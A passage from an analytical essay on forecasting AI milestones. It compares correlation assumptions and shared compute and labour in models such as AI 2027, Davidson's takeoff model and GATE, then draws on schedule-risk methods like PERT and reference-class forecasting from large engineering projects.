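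Shrinking doubling times greatly reduce the effect of uncertainty about what a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median estimate of the required time horizon is 10 working years, and his 90th percentile is 1,200. Starting from 15 minutes, a horizon that doubles every 4.5 months reaches these levels after 73 and 104 months, a difference of more than two and a half years. If the doubling times shrink, it reaches them after 37 and 41 months. In the simulated futures with this kind of growth, even a very large error in the requirement therefore hardly changes the forecast date.

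*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that can do every task humans can, however long it takes them, has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling can't reach in a finite time. Lifland also expects long tasks to share more skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, than short tasks do, so progress on them should come more suddenly. He now thinks he should have given this kind of growth more than a 45% chance. He replies to the nanosecond example that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is.

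The reply answers the nanosecond example, but the evidence for the particular curve is weak. Even if the horizon becomes infinite at some distant date, doubling times need not already be shrinking by 10%. Lifland's intuitions about the difficulty of coding projects implied that each doubling takes 7% less time at short horizons and 30% less at long ones. He kept a single rate because he found no better curve that was about as simple.

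The dispute matters less for the benchmarks-and-gaps model, where the time horizon has to grow only about thirtyfold. For this model, titotal objected that the forecasters had guessed the saturation date instead of using their fitted curve. Lifland considers it reasonable to adjust a fit by judgement, though he concedes in the response that there were problems in how the model joined RE-Bench to the time-horizon calculation.

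In his critique, titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit the past time horizons. Depending on the curve, superhuman coders arrive in less than a year, in about ten years or never. The response agrees that different lines through the same data can lead to very different conclusions. An 80% interval from a simulation that uses only a few of these curves is therefore likely to be too narrow, even if the forecaster chooses the correlation carefully.

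### The lognormal objection

Another reader argued that the lognormal distributions for doubling times give too much probability to extremely fast doubling, and proposed the inverse Gaussian, another skewed distribution, with the same mean and variance. Lifland replied that the two looked very similar when plotted for the doubling time in early 2025, which had an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. The reader accepted this and limited the objection to the doubling time after RE-Bench saturation.

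Changing the type of distribution makes little difference there either. The lognormal has an 80% interval of 0.5 to 18 months, and the matching inverse Gaussian has an interval of about 0.44 to 18.7 months. The objection to the distribution's width is stronger. The later estimate has a longer average doubling time than the early 2025 estimate, about 8 months instead of 5.4, but its 10th percentile is a fifth as long. The greater uncertainty therefore produces many of the model's earliest arrivals.

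The later estimate gives a range of 2.5 to 90 months for the five doublings in the time-horizon gap, compared with 12.5 to 45 months in the early 2025 estimate. Lifland and Jurkovic widened the interval because the trend might change and because RE-Bench covers a different mix of tasks from METR's full suite. Those are good reasons for more uncertainty, but they do not clearly justify a 10% chance that time horizons will double at least every two weeks.

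### Correlation compared with model structure

The largest change came from how the model treats AI's help with research. When titotal removed that help from Lifland's original benchmarks-and-gaps model, the median moved about four years later. Corrections to the time-horizon model, which doesn't add up correlated gaps, also had a large effect. The bug fix and the other improvements moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

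Correlation matters less for the median, but the estimated difference of 16 months between independence and a correlation of 0.7 is about as large as the effect of the whole May revision of benchmarks and gaps. Correlation also affects the earliest dates. At the 10th percentile, with the original speed-up formula, crossing the gaps after RE-Bench takes about 5 calendar months at a correlation of 0.7 and about 16 if the gaps are independent. Someone who thinks the different abilities have little in common should therefore be much more sceptical of a superhuman coder arriving within months of RE-Bench saturation, even if they accept all of Lifland's gap estimates.

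Raising the correlation from 0.7 to its maximum of 1 would reduce the median total from about 50 months to 42.5, bringing the median forward by only about four calendar months. In December 2025 the group replaced this approach with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which links progress at different stages through the compute and labour they share.

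## Models in which all stages draw on the same compute and labour

Every stage uses compute and research labour, so slow growth in either can delay all later stages. A model that directly represents the supply of chips produces correlated delays without a copula or a chosen correlation such as 0.7. The forecaster instead has to predict the growth of compute and labour and decide how far one can replace the other.

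### Compute growth and time-horizon growth

The simplest of these models leaves labour out. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive the result that METR's time horizon grows in proportion to the compute a company uses for research and development. Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute used to train a model, E the compute used for experiments and A the efficiency of the algorithms. They start from two equations:

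Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

In the first, the time horizon depends on effective compute, AC, which counts better algorithms as extra chips. In the second, algorithms improve faster when researchers can run more experiments. λ and β are both positive, and β makes each further percentage improvement harder to find.

Let g with a subscript stand for a quantity's growth rate. The first equation then gives

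g_Y = ε (g_C + g_A)

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Dividing the second equation by A shows that g_A is proportional to E^λ A^(−β). This stays constant only if λ g_E equals β g_A. When algorithms improve faster or more slowly than that, their growth rate drifts back towards

g_A = (λ/β) g_E

At recent rates of compute growth, half of any departure disappears within months. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of the company's research compute, both grow at the same rate g as the total, and

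g_Y = ε (1 + λ/β) g

Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so ε must have been roughly constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The derivation assumes that compute for experiments is the only limit on algorithmic progress, so adding AI researchers does not speed up progress in the model. Whitfill and colleagues point out that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself ever faster without more chips. If one began, their forecast would no longer apply. They also ignore the time a company needs to turn new chips into a finished model.

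Two steady trends are weak evidence that one causes the other. OpenAI's staff also grew, by about 60% a year, and a model in which people drove algorithmic progress could fit the same two trends.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested one part of the theory separately. If ε is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute for models that share the same algorithms. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families are suitable for this test because each contains models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. The researchers measured the Llama models' time horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated other time horizons from benchmark scores.

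One common slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the groups of results, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The test supports a stable link between training compute and time horizon, but it doesn't show whether experiments or people drive better algorithms. It also covers only two model families, and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models. Flattening would make a slowdown cause longer delays, because a company would need more compute for each further doubling of the time horizon. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for flattening, their estimated delay in reaching a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven.

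### How a slowdown delays near and distant milestones

Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months and compute growth then halves, so that each doubling takes 14 months. The table gives the waiting time for two milestones.

| Start of the slowdown | Milestone four doublings away | Milestone ten doublings away |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28 months | 70 months |
| Now | 56 months (28 later) | 140 months (70 later) |
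| In 28 months | 28 months (no delay) | 112 months (42 later) |

A slowdown that starts now delays both the nearer and the more distant milestone, but one that starts in 28 months delays only the more distant one. The correlation between their delays therefore depends on when the slowdown might start, and a single correlation coefficient cannot represent that dependence.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025, for their forecast. In that projection, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028, then more slowly. They forecast that a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that one at 80% reliability will arrive seven years later than the trend implies.

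The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% time horizon is four to six times shorter and so needs two or more extra doublings, all after the slowdown begins. If each doubling took 14 months instead of 7, those extra doublings would add only about a year and a half to the delay. The reported difference of three years implies that growth falls to roughly a third of its old rate.

These dates are very sensitive to spending plans. If growth fell to a third but the slowdown came a year later, the delay would shrink by two years, moving the 2033 date to about 2031. Plans have probably moved in that direction. In summer 2026, Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, said he expected more capital spending on AI than he had in December 2025.

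The 2029 baseline now looks late as well. With time horizons doubling every four months, the same milestone would come around the middle of 2027, as calculated earlier, before the projected slowdown starts. The slowdown could then cause no delay to that milestone, although it could still delay later ones.

Faster doubling also casts doubt on the proportional rule, under which a change from seven months to four would require research compute to grow 75% faster, unless something else changed. That other change may be reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error that companies began to scale up sharply in 2024. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, found this explanation very plausible in December 2025 and expected the boost to fade once reinforcement learning took up most training compute.

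### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Whitfill and colleagues take the path of compute as given. In the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson developed at Open Philanthropy, that path depends partly on what AI has already achieved. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how long takeoff would last. He defines takeoff as the period between AI being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and being able to automate all of them.

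Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

In these models, spending on research improves software and chips, which increases effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, including some of this research. Automation also makes the economy larger, which pays for more chips and research. A shortfall in investment therefore slows every later step, and the resulting delay in automation slows investment further.

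Research and deployment also depend on each other through chips. In Davidson's model, AI counts as able to automate a task only if there is enough compute to run the copies that would replace the people doing it. This requirement rarely causes much delay in his simulations. But he leaves out most of the lags between developing AI and using it, so his model covers deployment less fully than research.

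Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as 20% automation, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If human investment alone multiplied effective compute by about three each year, this increase would take around eight years. His full model includes more bottlenecks, so it gives about 12 years without help from AI. With that help, it gives about five years. The median across his simulations is about three years.

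An error in a shared input moves all the dates in such a model. In Davidson's simulations, the median date for full automation is 2043. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and updating the inputs moves the model's medians to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Davidson's simulated uncertainty

The main simulation in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* draws 10,000 sets of inputs. For each input, the forecaster supplies an aggressive value, a best guess and a conservative value, which the program treats as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution. According to the instructions for the code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, users can also set rank correlations between groups of inputs in a spreadsheet. The instructions do not list the correlations used for the published results.

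At least two inputs, the effective compute needed for full automation and the gap between 20% and full automation, are certainly dependent. If full automation needs only 100 times more effective compute than the largest training run so far, the gap cannot be more than a factor of 100. Simulations in which AGI is easy to build therefore have small gaps. This restriction reduces the median gap from a factor of 10,000 to about 2,000.

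The published results also illustrate the common mistake of estimating the time between two milestones by subtracting their median forecast dates.

| Period | Median start | Median end | Difference | Median length | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI short of AGI, to AGI | 2038.8 | 2043.2 | 4.4 years | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 5.0 years | 2.9 years | 5.1 years |

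Subtracting the medians makes the first period look almost twice as long as it is in the median simulation, because the median start date and the median end date usually come from different simulations. Suppose the period is equally likely to run from 2030 to 2040, from 2036 to 2037, or from 2040 to 2042. The median start is 2036 and the median end is 2040, a difference of four years, but the median of the three lengths (10, 1 and 2 years) is two years.

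In Davidson's results, the differences between the medians are close to the mean takeoff lengths. This is expected when start dates vary widely and lengths have a long tail. The difference between the medians is then roughly the average length among futures that start near the median date, and a few very long takeoffs raise that average.

Davidson's takeoff lengths also leave out some of the slowest futures, the 11% of simulations that do not reach full automation by 2100. The published 80% interval, from 0.8 to 12.5 years, would have a higher upper end if it included them. His personal interval is wider, at 0.3 to 20 years.

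### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models investment in more detail. Its first part converts investment into effective compute, its second converts effective compute into automated tasks, and its third calculates the resulting economic output and how much of it goes back into AI. With the model's median settings, AGI arrives in 2034.

Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute used to run the trained system determines how many digital workers there are. Both draw on the same chips, but more of one can partly make up for less of the other. In one of the paper's examples, using up to 100 times as much compute to run a system is equivalent to training it with ten times as much. A company that cannot train a larger model can therefore still automate some harder tasks by using more compute to run the model it has. This weakens the link between training delays and deployment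 delays, provided there are enough chips to run the system.

Better software makes every existing chip more productive, whereas better hardware helps only as companies buy new chips. A setback in software research therefore affects the whole stock of chips at once. The cost of chips also rises steeply when companies collectively try to expand the stock quickly, so a shortage cannot end immediately, however much investors are willing to spend.

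In GATE, a single planner divides resources between AI and everything else to maximise people's long-run consumption. Real AI companies compete, hide plans from one another and respond to short-term profits. The model is therefore better suited to comparing scenarios than to estimating how likely AI is to reach a milestone by a given date.

Its treatment of uncertainty has a similar limit. Users can set the parameters to their 5th percentile, median or 95th percentile values and compare the results. The low and high results match the 5th and 95th percentiles of the forecast only if the parameters are perfectly correlated. If a result depended equally on four independent, normally distributed parameters, setting all four to their 95th percentile would give a value that only about one simulation in 2,000 would exceed.

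An optional addition to GATE makes the planner uncertain too. For example, the planner might give equal probability to automation stalling at 30%, 60% or 90% of tasks, or never stalling. Once AI has automated more than 30%, the planner rules out the first possibility and gives each of the others a probability of one third. Doubt reduces early investment and so delays all the later stages, until progress removes the doubt. Full automation is always the true outcome in the model, so GATE can simulate investors who fear a permanent stall, but not the stall itself.

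### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 focuses on research inside the leading AI company. Its first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace an AI project's whole coding staff. The second ends with an AI that matches the best human at research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The third leads to superintelligence.

The model uses the same equations throughout. People and AI systems supply coding labour, which improves software when combined with research taste and experiment compute. Better software and more training compute make AI more capable, which speeds up further research. The model estimates when the automated coder will arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon against effective compute instead of calendar time, so slower growth in chips or staff delays the milestone.

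At its median settings, this model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The group's earlier time-horizon model predicted January 2027 under the assumption of faster-than-exponential growth. Of the five-year difference, about one year comes from treating compute for experiments as a separate requirement, one from lower forecasts of compute and staff, two from expecting less help from AI before it can fully automate coding, and one from other revised estimates.

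Eli Lifland's simulations gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. His all-things-considered median was mid-2032, with an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085. He chose a later date mainly because the model might contain mistakes and training data might be scarcer than the model assumes. A shortage of data would be another shared cause of delay, but the model includes data only by assuming that it improves in step with algorithms.

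The modellers also correlate some of the inputs directly. In a simulation where coding ability improves quickly for a given increase in effective compute, research taste tends to as well. This correlation makes sense if both depend on how well current training methods work, but it is a judgement about AI research rather than a measured relationship.

### Whether short timelines imply a fast takeoff

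Those correlations affect how the wait for automated coding relates to the time from there to superintelligence. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gives the main reason to expect a positive correlation, which is that nobody knows how much capability a given amount of compute and algorithmic progress will produce. If automating coding takes less of these than expected, reaching superintelligence probably will too. Both stages share this unknown rate, as in the earlier gamma example.

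Another reason, according to Davidson, is that if AGI is easy to build, the largest training run will still be using a small share of the world's AI chips when takeoff begins. A company can then increase effective compute quickly by taking a larger share. If AGI is hard to build, that share will already be large, and further growth will have to wait for new chips.

Suppose AI has fully automated research, and only its research taste continues to improve. At the median settings of the AI Futures simulations, each doubling of research speed then takes about 1.2 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, five doublings take about 30 months. In the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, the ratio was about 0.7, so the same five doublings would take about 11 months.

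Takeoff at least that fast, with b below 0.7, occurs in 17% of all simulations but in 35% of those with a superhuman coder in 2027. Simulations with b below 0.7 are therefore about 2.6 times as likely as the rest to produce a superhuman coder in 2027. Still, almost two thirds of the simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027 have a slower takeoff. These percentages reflect the modellers' assumptions, so they are not separate evidence that the real quantities are correlated.

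Kokotajlo doubts that short timelines imply a faster takeoff. During a long wait for an automated coder, companies would accumulate enormous numbers of chips. The first methods to succeed might also use compute very inefficiently, which would leave a lot of room for quick improvement. On this view, an automated coder that arrived late could lead to an extremely fast takeoff.

His argument and Davidson's concern different uses of compute. If AI arrives late, there is less room to scale up the largest training run, as Davidson says, but there are more chips to run AI researchers on. Which effect is stronger depends on whether takeoff comes mainly from bigger training runs or from research by AI.

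Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* identifies another link in the opposite direction. If the total effective compute needed for AGI is fixed, AGI arrives later when takeoff is faster, because earlier AI systems do less to speed up research. Early AGI therefore goes with slow takeoff among simulations with the same requirement, although it goes with fast takeoff across simulations with different requirements.

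The sign of the correlation between the wait for automated coding and the length of the takeoff affects how uncertain the date of superintelligence is. Suppose the standard deviation is four years for the wait and two years for the takeoff. The standard deviation of the total is then 5.3 years if the correlation is 0.5, 4.5 years if the two are independent and 3.5 years if the correlation is −0.5. A forecaster persuaded by Kokotajlo should therefore use a narrower interval for superintelligence than one persuaded by Lifland, even if they agree about each stage.

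### The 2026 updates

In summer 2026 the AI Futures group added two methods, neither based on METR's time horizon, for estimating when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies.

In a simplified version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

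Current uplift is hard to measure. In April 2026, Anthropic employees estimated it at 4 on average, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this range was too low because people who rely on AI were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, the automated coder would be 13 months away if uplift today is 4, and 33 months away if it is 1.2.

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because all three methods use the same projections of compute and staff and the same feedback from AI research, and one person chose the settings. If compute grew more slowly than he expected, all three dates would be too early.

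The update also added the time a company needs to retrain its models before it can benefit from new algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. To allow for other steps that more labour cannot speed up, Halstead gave a 25% chance that takeoff must last at least six months. He also lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the probability of one by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

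All these forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of when an automated coder will actually arrive should therefore have a later median and a longer late tail. The group had not previously made clear whether its forecasts allowed for government intervention, and its members had interpreted the question differently. This makes the new forecasts harder to compare with the older ones, since part of any change may come from the new definition.

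### Whether AI labour can replace scarce compute

If AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, a compute slowdown will matter much less once AI can automate coding. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour to their model. They replace experimental compute E with a combination of compute and labour, L:

E^(1−α) L^α

Setting α to 0.67, an estimate for OpenAI, gives labour twice the weight of compute. If staff keep growing by 60% a year, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because the number of chips has grown far faster than the number of staff, and because training still needs compute directly.

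AI labour could grow much faster than human staff. Under the same estimates, if compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep time horizons on their old trend. Hiring people could not produce that growth, but adding AI systems might, at least for a while.

This calculation depends on a formula, known as Cobb-Douglas, in which enough labour can always compensate for a lack of compute. Davidson uses a more general formula, with a limit on how far one can replace the other:

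[α L^ρ + (1 − α) E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As ρ approaches zero, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula. When ρ is negative, scarce compute limits research no matter how much labour there is. Davidson's best guess for ρ in the economy as a whole is −0.5. The table shows the multiple by which total research effort rises, with compute constant and α at 0.67.

| Increase in labour | Cobb-Douglas | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −2 |
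|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 100 times | 22 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 times | 480 | 8.8 | 1.7 |

The three versions give almost the same forecast after labour doubles, but very different forecasts after it increases a hundredfold. The history of AI companies, whose staff grew while their compute grew even faster, is therefore weak evidence about what a sudden abundance of AI labour would do. Davidson describes his evidence on such bottlenecks as only weakly relevant. The question does not arise in GATE, where progress depends on total research spending, with no separation between labour and compute.

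Lifland thinks companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Better research taste would also help, because a company that chooses its experiments well learns more from the same chips. Halstead cites unpublished preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste. But the tasks had answers that are easy to check, and METR's exercise in designing evaluations suggests models are weaker where success is harder to judge.

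Compute still limits progress in the AI Futures Model. Additional coding labour helps less and less because researchers have to wait for experiments to run, and in some simulations takeoff stalls until the company has more chips. AI labour also runs on chips, so a severe shortage would reduce the number of AI researchers as well as experiments, unless better software let each copy run on less compute.

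Whitfill and colleagues' near-proportional rule is a reasonable approximation for the stages before automated coding, because human labour cannot grow fast enough to offset a large compute slowdown. For later stages, the evidence is too weak to choose between the columns of the table. An AI company could learn more by giving some research teams ten times as much AI labour but no more compute for experiments. If their research effort rose nearly fivefold, the result would favour the Cobb-Douglas formula. If it less than doubled, that would mean a chip shortage could delay the later stages almost as much as the earlier ones.

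## Evidence from the schedules of large engineering projects

Engineers have been adding up the uncertain durations of project tasks since the 1950s, and unlike AI forecasters, they can compare their forecasts with many finished projects. Their records show how far dates slip when planners treat the parts of a project as independent, though some of the lessons do not apply to AI research.

### PERT and the critical path

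The US Navy developed PERT to manage its programme for Polaris, a submarine-launched ballistic missile, which involved perhaps 5,000 events or more. The name first stood for Program Evaluation Research Task. The Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) sets out the method. For each activity, an engineer gives an optimistic time a, a most likely time M and a pessimistic time b. PERT converts these into a mean and a standard deviation:

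mean = (a + 4M + b)/6

standard deviation = (b − a)/6

If the three estimates are 10, 12 and 20 weeks, the mean is 13 weeks and the standard deviation is about 1.7 weeks. The planner then finds the critical path, the chain of activities with the longest total expected time, and adds the means and variances along it. The planner models the finish date as a normal distribution with the total mean and variance.

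Adding only the variances assumes that the activities are independent. Ten of these activities in a row have an expected total of 130 weeks and a standard deviation of 5.3 weeks, so PERT gives a 90% chance of finishing by week 137. If each pair of durations had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would be 12.4 weeks and the chance of finishing by week 137 would be about 71%.

The inputs also leave out many shared causes of delay. The Navy asked for a pessimistic time that the work would not exceed "barring acts of God". These included wrecks, unusual strikes and the failure of a research project that every expert had expected to succeed. PERT's range therefore applies only if no such event happens, much like the AI 2027 simulations that exclude wars and pandemics.

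The Navy had good reason to split the programme into small activities, because engineers were less likely to repeat the official date when they estimated tasks smaller than those in the published schedules. Splitting can therefore make the average more accurate, even though assuming that delays are independent makes the range too narrow.

### Early criticism of PERT

PERT considers only the path with the longest expected time. Another path may turn out to take longer, so PERT underestimates the expected duration of the project. The Navy report acknowledged this bias and gave an example with two parallel activities, each with a mean of 12 months and a standard deviation of one month. The expected time to finish both was about 12.5 months. The report's guess was that the bias for the whole programme might be a couple of months.

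The error can be much larger for the probability of meeting a deadline. Suppose ten parallel paths each have a 50% chance of finishing within a year. PERT uses only one path in its calculation, so it gives a probability of 50%. If the paths are independent, the chance that all ten finish in time is about 0.1%, and if their correlation is 0.5, it is 9%. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network*, published in 1966, describes a real project in which this bias was so large that the manager would think his chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor.

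Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, proposed simulating the whole network instead. Each round draws a duration for every activity and finds the longest path. The share of rounds in which an activity lies on that path is its criticality index, which managers can use to judge how much attention the activity needs. Van Slyke calculated that about 10,000 rounds would give the mean to within a fiftieth of a standard deviation, with 95% probability. He also noted that a simulation could easily include correlated durations, but he considered the data at least as hard to get for simulation as for ordinary PERT.

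### PERT's forecasts compared with finished projects

In *PERT 21*, Trietsch and Baker (2011) tested the independence assumption on two groups of completed projects, using the total time spent on each project's activities. Eight of the nine projects in one group would have missed a deadline that PERT gave a 90% chance of meeting, mainly because the original estimates were too optimistic. This group therefore provides little evidence about correlation.

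Five projects give better evidence. If PERT's distributions were right, the projects' actual durations should have been spread evenly across the predicted percentiles. They fell at the 0.1st, 0.7th, 39th, 83rd and 99.7th percentiles. With correct distributions, the chance of at least three out of five landing below the 1st percentile or above the 99th is about 1 in 13,000. Two of the three extreme projects took much less time than expected, so general optimism cannot explain the result. Activities within a project tended to run short or long together.

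Trietsch and Baker model this by multiplying every activity's duration by one factor for the whole project:

Yⱼ = B Xⱼ

Here Xⱼ is the separate part of activity j's duration and B is the shared factor, which might reflect a team's productivity or a consistent error in its estimates. B plays the same role as the shared unknown rate described earlier. Planners can estimate B's distribution from the ratio of actual to planned times in past projects. Using the other projects in the group as history, this method set 90% deadlines that eight of the nine projects would have met, though fourteen projects are still a small sample.

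In the model, correlations too small to notice can also matter in a large project. Suppose 100 activities are done in sequence, and the separate part of each has a standard deviation equal to its mean, which is about the median in the data that Trietsch and Baker review. If the activities are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 10% of its mean. If the shared factor B instead has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, that figure rises to 32%, even though the correlation between any two activities is only 0.08. Clemen and Reilly's students were wrong by about 0.25 on average when they estimated correlations between familiar financial variables. Asking experts about pairs of activities could therefore easily miss a shared factor that triples the uncertainty of the total, whereas past projects would reveal it.

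### Hulett's risk-driver method

The risk-driver method replaces one general factor with named causes. Hulett (2013), in *Use of the Risk Driver Method in Monte Carlo Simulation*, describes these steps:

1. List the main risks to the project, using its risk register and interviews with its specialists. Even a very large project may need only 20 to 40.
2. Give each risk a probability and a range of effects, expressed as multiples of an activity's planned duration.
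3. Attach each risk to every activity it would affect.
4. In each simulated future, decide at random whether each risk occurs. If it does, draw one multiplier and apply it to all the attached activities.
5. Calculate the finish date from the resulting durations, and repeat.

Suppose two activities should each take 100 days. They share a risk that has a 50% chance of occurring. If it occurs, it multiplies both durations by the same factor, which is between 0.95 and 1.15 and most likely 1.05. With a factor of 1.10, for example, both activities take 110 days. If there are no other risks, their durations are always equal, so the correlation between them is 1.

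Now give each activity a risk of its own. The first has a 45% chance of a multiplier between 1.0 and 1.2, and the second a 25% chance of one between 0.8 and 1.05. If only the first activity's own risk occurs, with a multiplier of 1.08, the first activity takes 119 days and the second still takes 110. Hulett reports a correlation of 37% for these inputs. A direct calculation gives nearly the same answer:

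covariance = 1.045 × 0.983 × 0.00146 ≈ 0.00150

correlation = 0.00150 / √(0.00499 × 0.00298) ≈ 0.39

In the first line, 1.045 and 0.983 are the average multipliers from the two separate risks and 0.00146 is the variance of the shared multiplier. The second line divides by the standard deviations of the activities' combined multipliers to give the correlation, so the planner doesn't have to guess it. If the shared risk were more serious, with a multiplier between 1.1 and 1.3, the correlation would rise to 0.80.

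Hulett applies the method to an invented project to build a probe for Europa, a moon of Jupiter. The project has less than a 1% chance of finishing by the planned date in April 2020, and the 80th percentile is almost a year later. Problems with funding from Congress account for 135 days of that delay, more than any other risk. The testing risk is certain to occur and has a larger effect on each activity it applies to, but removing it after the funding risk saves only 49 more days. Hulett suggests that funding matters most because it affects nearly every activity. Reducing the chance of funding problems from 70% to 30% would make the 80th percentile 92 days earlier, an estimate that a correlation coefficient cannot provide.

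### Correlations in government cost and schedule estimates

GAO says that government analysts often lack data on correlations and that experts usually set the coefficients. Its schedule guidance gives no default value. Cost analysts without data have often used 0.2, which Stephen Book of the Aerospace Corporation proposed in 1999. He reasoned that ignoring a correlation of 0.2 already causes much of the error that ignoring a stronger one would. This default protects against a large mistake, but it is not an estimate of how strongly real activities are correlated.

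There are several reasons to assume a positive correlation. GAO gives the example of a planner who estimates the time for design, fabrication and testing from the same assumption about how mature a technology is. The National Academy of Construction's *An Overview of Correlation* adds shared managers and staff, and optimism bias. Optimism makes errors correlated even when the activities are unconnected, because the same people estimated all of them. The same applies to an AI forecaster who estimates seven capability gaps in one sitting.

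NASA requires some projects to show a 70% chance of meeting both their cost and schedule targets. Smart's *Beyond Correlation* uses a correlation of 0.6 between cost and schedule. With that correlation, a project that sets each target at its 80th percentile has about a 70% chance of meeting both, compared with 64% if cost and schedule were independent.

Smart, who directed cost analysis at the US Missile Defense Agency, argues that correlation alone is not enough. In one of his simulated outcomes with a Gaussian copula, a project takes 156 months instead of the expected 100 but costs only $37 million more than the expected $1 billion. He considers this implausible because a delay that long should also be expensive. He recommends a t copula instead. With the two degrees of freedom he uses, a project with an extremely long schedule has a 45% chance of also having an extremely high cost, in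 the limit described earlier.

But the t copula has a similar problem. Because it is symmetric, it also gives about a 4% chance that an extremely long schedule comes with an extremely low cost, while the Gaussian copula gives zero. Modeling a failed test as a risk driver that raises both cost and duration would avoid both kinds of implausible result.

Smart partly blames over-reliance on correlation for cost growth, which averages 50% in development programmes at NASA and the Defense Department. But changing the copula, which models how the costs depend on one another, does not change the expected total cost, so it cannot correct an average that is too low. The individual estimates must have been too low, or the budgets must have left out events that later happened.

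There is little evidence on whether official confidence levels are accurate. Phillips, Amratia and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Implementation of AI-based risk management processes on construction megaprojects*, say that no critical literature demonstrates that conventional schedule risk analysis works. They write for a company that sells a competing method, but Trietsch and Baker likewise found no evidence that anyone had successfully validated PERT's calculations on field data.

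### Overruns and reference-class forecasting

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) provides some of the best-known data on overruns. It compared the actual costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates made when governments decided to build them. Costs exceeded the estimates in almost nine out of ten projects. Across the whole sample, actual costs averaged 28% above the estimates, with average overruns of 45% for rail and 20% for roads.

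A minority of projects with very large overruns can account for the entire average overrun. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) studied 1,471 information technology projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. One project in six exceeded its budget by 200% on average and its schedule by almost 70%. These projects add 33 percentage points to the overall average cost overrun, so the other five sixths must have finished about 8% under budget on average. A planner who dismissed the worst cases as exceptions would conclude that such projects tend to cost less than expected.

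Delays have a long tail too. Phillips and colleagues report on more than 740,000 construction schedules, in which 85% of large projects finished late. A quarter were at least 230 days late and a tenth more than a year. The COVID-19 pandemic was a common shock, and the median delay rose from 80 to 214 days.

In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, collects the ratio of actual to planned cost or duration for each, and applies the distribution of ratios to the new plan. Flyvbjerg helped prepare guidance based on this method for Britain's transport department in 2004. The guidance recommended adding 40% to a rail project's estimated cost for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

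This method does not require an estimate of the correlation between stages, because a past project's total already includes every delay that its stages shared, as well as risks that nobody would have listed. But the projects in the class may share causes of delay. For example, a thousand projects from a decade without a pandemic provide only one decade of evidence about shocks that affect them all. The 80th percentile of such a class is therefore less certain than its sample size suggests.

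### How far the record applies to AI

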